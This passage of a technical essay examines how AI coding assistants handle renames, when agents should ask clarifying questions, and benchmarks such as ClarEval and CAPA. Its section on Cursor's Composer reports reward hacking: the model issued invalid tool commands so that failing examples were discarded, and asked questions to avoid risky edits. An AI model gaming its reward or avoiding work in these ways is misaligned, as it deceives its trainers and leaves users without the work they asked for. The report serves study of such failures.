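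Training on no-edit examples can teach a model this kind of restraint, and EditFlow's filter applies it from outside the model by holding suggestions back until they fit. The settings that developers can change themselves are cruder because they wait for a fixed time rather than for a particular piece of evidence. Visual Studio Code's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* lists a minimum delay before suggestions appear, set to zero by default, and Zed has added a configurable delay. A half-second delay would hide the deletion from a developer who types `d` straight away, but not from one who stops for two seconds to think of a name. It would also make every good suggestion arrive half a second later.

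An editor can also keep a suggestion hidden until the developer wants it. VS Code can collapse a suggested edit to an arrow in the margin, or turn suggestions off for five minutes at a time. Zed's subtle mode hides predictions until the developer asks for them. Hiding suggestions protects developers from distraction in the middle of a rename, but when they look, they may find the same wrong deletion.

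### When a question is worth the interruption

A next edit suggestion works like a question that the developer answers by pressing Tab or carrying on, but it presents only one interpretation. After the developer deletes `timeout`, the editor could ask whether they are renaming the parameter or removing it. But reading that question would take longer than typing the first letter of `deadline`, which would answer it.

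An agent is in a different position because waiting rarely brings it more evidence. The developer has written a request and may have turned to something else. Let *q* be the chance that an answer would change what the agent does, *C* the time it would take to find and undo the wrong choice, and *A* the time it takes to answer. Asking saves time on average when:

```
q × C > A
```

If an answer takes 20 seconds and a wrong choice takes ten minutes to find and undo, the agent should ask whenever *q* is above 20 / 600, or about 3%. *q* was well above that for the unused parameter in `fetch_cached`, which the agent in the earlier example removed instead of renaming, so it should have asked. It shouldn't ask about the name of a temporary variable that the developer could change in five seconds, because fixing a wrong choice would take less time than answering the question.

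The effort needed to answer a question also depends on how the assistant presents it. Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) introduced a tool that lets agents ask questions instead of making assumptions. It displays a short list of answers, highlights a recommended one and accepts free text. Developers can pick an answer by typing its number. VS Code's planning agent explores the code first, then asks questions before it commits to a plan. This order suits the `fetch_cached` case, because an assistant has to find the unused parameter before it can ask about it.

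Highlighting a recommended answer makes replying faster, but it could bring back the problem with Tab. If that answer is to remove the unused parameter, some developers will probably choose it out of habit.

### How well do agents ask?

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested how well coding agents find out what a vague request leaves out. They took 750 programming problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a newer collection of competition problems. GPT-4o then rewrote each problem in three ways, which gave 2,250 test items:

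- **Missing goal:** the request gives the background but omits what the program should achieve.
- **Missing premises:** the request omits technical constraints, such as the order in which to sort a list.
- **Ambiguous terminology:** a loose expression such as "clean up" replaces an exact term.

Three senior engineers reviewed the items, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them.

Each of the eleven agents took two tests. In one, it could reply to the vague request only once, and the researchers checked which of the missing points its questions covered. In the other, it held a conversation with a simulated user, a program that gave scripted and sometimes incomplete answers. These are the results for six of the agents:

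| Agent | Key points of intent covered in first reply | Missing premises spotted in first reply | Missing premises resolved by the end | Average turn when resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 86.7% | 66.1% | 95.1% | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 84.7% | 62.9% | 93.0% | 1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.2% | 63.1% | 82.3% | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 85.5% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 2.40 |
| Aider-GPT5 | 83.3% | 58.8% | 39.6% | 1.58 |
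| CodeLlama-70B | 81.7% | 53.5% | 38.5% | 1.60 |

The models' first replies were fairly similar, but their conversations differed a great deal. GPT5-Coder tended to put all its questions in one message. Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and later ask about the sort order. An agent renaming `timeout` would do better to ask in one message whether to keep the unused parameter and whether outside callers still rely on the old name.

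The last column counts only the premises that an agent resolved, so it can mislead when read alone. CodeLlama-70B looks quick, but it left more than 60% of the premises unresolved. Li and colleagues also calculated a score that gives less credit for premises resolved later and none for premises never resolved. GPT5-Coder scored highest at 0.722, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.605, while CodeLlama-70B scored lowest at 0.279.

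They also measured how much worse an assistant does when it doesn't ask about vague problems. GPT-4o solved 89.02% of the problems with full information and 8.94% when it had to write code straight from the vague versions. It did worst with ambiguous terminology (6.71%), followed by missing goals (9.76%) and missing premises (10.37%). These percentages correspond to 11, 16 and 17 problems out of 164, the size of the full HumanEval set, so the ranking depends on differences of only a few problems. Asking perfect questions could recover at most the 80-point gap, since the researchers supplied the missing information themselves instead of letting GPT-4o ask for it.

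In ClarEval, every request was vague and all the agents had instructions to seek clarification. The test therefore measures how good an agent's questions are, but not whether it can tell when to ask one. An agent that questioned every request, even the clear ones, could score as well as one that asked only when necessary.

### Deciding whether to ask

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes an assistant that decides in a separate step whether to ask a clarifying question. A small classifier first rates the request's clarity on a four-point scale. If the request is clear enough, the assistant answers it. Otherwise, a second model writes one or more questions, and the classifier rates the request again together with the developer's reply. These steps repeat until the request is clear enough or the assistant reaches a limit.

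In one example, a developer submitted an unfinished function called `fetchUserData`, with a comment that said to fetch the data. An ordinary model explained what the function was for instead of writing it. The new assistant asked what the function should return and what should happen if the request failed. The developer answered only the first question, which was enough for the classifier to let the assistant write the code.

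GPT-4o-mini generated 4,161 rated requests to train the classifier and 9,969 requests with matching questions to train the second model. Student research assistants compared the trained model's questions on 100 vague requests with those from the same model before training. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases and for fit with the task in 45%, with many ties. Users preferred the new assistant's final answers in 78% to 82% of cases, depending on the criterion.

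The second model has only a billion parameters, so larger models may need less help with their questions. The comparison of questions supports training a model to ask better ones. But it used only requests that Darji and Lutellier had checked by hand for vagueness, so it can't show how often the classifier would interrupt someone whose request was already clear.

### Remembering earlier answers

An assistant can ask fewer questions by reusing what the developer has already told it. If the developer explained last week that they keep unused parameters so that functions stay interchangeable, the assistant shouldn't need to ask about `fetch_cached`.

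*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CAPA to test this. In one example, a user asks an assistant to "normalize" some data, which can mean scaling the values to a fixed range or expressing each value as a distance from the average. This user always means the same one, and a colleague would remember which.

CAPA has 60 combinations of a simulated user and a pair of habits that make the user's requests vague. For each combination, a model can receive five finished conversations before attempting five new tasks, for a total of 300 test tasks. The model has up to eight replies in which to ask questions or submit code. Across 12 models, adding the same user's past conversations raised the share of tasks solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points on average. The share eventually solved rose by only 6.8 points, so history mainly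 helped models reach a correct answer sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with first-reply success rising from 24.3% to 60.3%.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that models learn a particular user's habits. But the researchers also gave three of the models conversations from other users, and much of the improvement remained:

| First-reply success | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
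| No history | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users' history | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Same user's history | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Same user's history, checked first | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

Other people's conversations produced about 93% of GPT-5.5's gain. Perhaps seeing finished examples made the model more willing to write code immediately. There is stronger evidence that GLM-5.2 learned about the user, since the user's own history added another 12 points.

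In the last row's method, a second model first checks whether the history contains consistent evidence about the current ambiguity. If so, it points the assistant to the most useful earlier conversation. If not, it identifies what remains unclear so that the assistant can ask. This improved all three models' first replies but changed their eventual success by no more than a percentage point. Using either of two general memory systems worked less well for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 than giving them the full conversations, and results for GPT-5.5 were mixed. Xu and colleagues suggest that these systems store facts about the user without checking whether those facts settle the current question.

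The simulated users never changed their habits, but real developers do. Someone who kept an unused parameter last week may want to remove one today. A first reply in CAPA can also fail either because the model asked a question or because it wrote the wrong code. The scores therefore don't show whether memory makes models more likely to guess wrongly.

### How Composer learned to ask too much

Asking can also become a way to avoid work. Cursor discovered this while training Composer, its model for agents, on users' reactions. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts the reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, checks that it hasn't become worse and releases it. A round takes about five hours, so most of the data comes from the version that Cursor is training.

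The method improved the product. In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

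The loophole involving questions was harder to recognise. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues do want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses". Composer made fewer and fewer edits, and the rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

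A simplified reward shows how a model can learn to keep asking questions. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit, editing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking is better. The developer answers, but the task is hard and the chance rises only to 45%. Editing now averages −0.1, so asking again is still better, and it remains so as long as the chance stays below 50%.

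A penalty of 0.15 for each question would change this. A model that compares only the next step would still ask the first question, since −0.15 is better than −0.2, but would then make the edit, since −0.1 is better than −0.15. This is only an illustration, as Cursor hasn't published its new formula. The right penalty would also depend on how much time a question takes and how much harm a wrong edit does.

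An increase in questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is getting better at working out what developers want. ClarEval's scores wouldn't reveal Composer's problem, because an agent can earn full marks for its questions without finishing the task. Cursor could see the problem because it also tracked how often Composer made edits.

### What a rename command does

Asking can establish that the developer wants a rename, but the assistant or editor must still change every use of the name correctly. Code editors could do this long before they had language models. JetBrains' *Rename refactoring* describes the usual procedure, in which the developer places the cursor on a name, presses a shortcut and types the new one. The editor then updates every reference, first showing a preview if the developer wants one.

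In many editors, a language server works out the edits for a rename. The editor sends the server the cursor position and the new name. The server identifies the *symbol* at that position (the particular variable, parameter or function that the name refers to), finds its references and returns a list of replacements. Go's language server, for example, checks the types in the surrounding package, locates the reference and confirms that it can rename the symbol.

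Suppose the developer hasn't deleted anything yet and uses this command on `timeout` in the first line of `fetch`. The replacements would be:

```
line 1:  timeout → deadline
line 2:  timeout → deadline
line 3:  timeout → deadline
line 4:  timeout → deadline
```

Every item on the list replaces the old name with the new one, so the function keeps the same number of parameters and each call inside it keeps the same number of arguments. The command can't turn the rename into a deletion, because that would require an empty new name, which isn't valid in Python, and would still leave the commas behind. It also won't change the first two uses and miss `conn.read(timeout)` if the server has found all the references.

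The command also distinguishes between symbols that share a name. The `timeout` parameters in `fetch` and `fetch_cached` are different symbols, although a text search finds both. If the developer wants `deadline` throughout the project, someone has to run the command once for each function. In the call `get(url, timeout=5)`, `get` can refer to either function, depending on whether the program is offline, so a language server may not be able to determine which parameter `timeout` belongs to.

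### What the command needs first

The editor's rename command can't run without the new name, so it can't help an assistant just after the developer deletes `timeout`, when it isn't yet clear whether the developer will type a new name.

The rename command also needs a correct index, the language server's record of where each symbol appears. The source code of clangd, the LLVM project's language server for C and C++, lists several reasons for refusing a rename, including a missing index, no symbol at the cursor, more than one symbol there, or a kind of symbol that the command doesn't support. These refusals are safe because they leave the code unchanged. The protocol between editors and language servers also lets an editor check whether a rename is valid before running it, and lsp-devtools' *rename* lists VS Code and Neovim among the editors that support this.

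An incomplete rename is worse than a refusal, because a developer who assumes that the rename command is always complete may not look for the uses it missed. In the forum thread *Rename Symbol for methods not working as expected (resolved)*, a Cursor user found that the command worked for classes but missed some uses of methods. People who replied pointed out that the command depends on the language server and asked whether the TypeScript project was set up correctly.

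Finally, either the developer or the assistant has to decide whether a change is a rename. The Cursor user who asked for automatic renaming in *Enhance Copilot++ to handle symbol renaming* found it faster to run the rename command by hand than to accept the assistant's changes a few lines at a time. But if the developer changes `timeout` to `limit` inside the call to `connect` only because that call should use a different variable, an automatic rename would wrongly change the other three places too. An ordinary next edit suggestion might make the same mistake, but a rename command can also make it in files the developer isn't looking at.

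Timing is also a problem. The strongest sign of a rename is that the developer has replaced `timeout` with `deadline` on the top line, but by then the old parameter no longer exists. A language server search for references to `deadline` would find only the one on the top line, because the body still uses `timeout`. The editor would have to look up the references in the version from before the edit, then apply the new name to the three that remain. It would also have to detect when the developer has finished typing, since `dead` is a valid name too. Waiting until the cursor leaves the word would usually be enough.

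### What current editors combine

JetBrains offers the most direct combination of AI suggestions and the editor's own refactoring commands. Its help page *Next edit suggestions* (August 2026) describes a setting called "Suggest refactorings", which lets AI Assistant base its suggestions on commands such as Rename. The developer presses Tab to go to a suggestion and Tab again to apply it.

This division of work is sensible because the assistant infers whether a rename is under way, which a language server can't do, and the rename command provides the edits, which a language model can get wrong. The developer then confirms the rename by pressing Tab a second time. JetBrains doesn't publish how often the assistant suggests a rename that nobody wanted, so it isn't clear how well it infers when one is under way.

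VS Code's current documentation says that after a developer renames a variable once, Copilot suggests updating it elsewhere in the file. The documentation presents these updates as ordinary next edit suggestions and doesn't mention the rename command, which developers can still run themselves.

Zed uses the language server only to supply Zeta2 with definitions, and the model still writes the edit. In March 2026, Zed was also planning a feature called jumps, which would take the developer to places where a recent edit had caused an error and suggest a fix. For the half-finished `fetch`, this would correctly lead to the three uses of `timeout`. The errors wouldn't determine whether to rename or remove `timeout` there, since either change would clear them.

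Agents can use language servers too. In Microsoft's Visual Studio, a separate product from VS Code, they have a tool that looks up all the references to a symbol. In an example from Akinci (2026), it found 18 references to one data structure. Visual Studio Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) added a rename tool for agents and updated the one that finds uses. The forum post *Use native vscode api for renaming* reports that Cursor's AI seemed to rename variables only in the files it had in its context. A rename tool could help with this problem because a language server can search the whole project without the model having to read it.

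An agent may not use the rename tool even when it has access to it. The VS Code team found that agents strongly preferred `grep`, a text search program that the team considers inferior for renaming. Developers can get around this by naming the tool in their request or by adding an instruction file that tells the agent when to use it.

An agent that always used the rename tool could still go wrong with `fetch_cached`. The tool would rename the parameter correctly, but the code checker would still report it as unused, and the agent could then remove it in a separate edit. The agent should instead ask the developer, or leave the parameter alone and mention it in its report.
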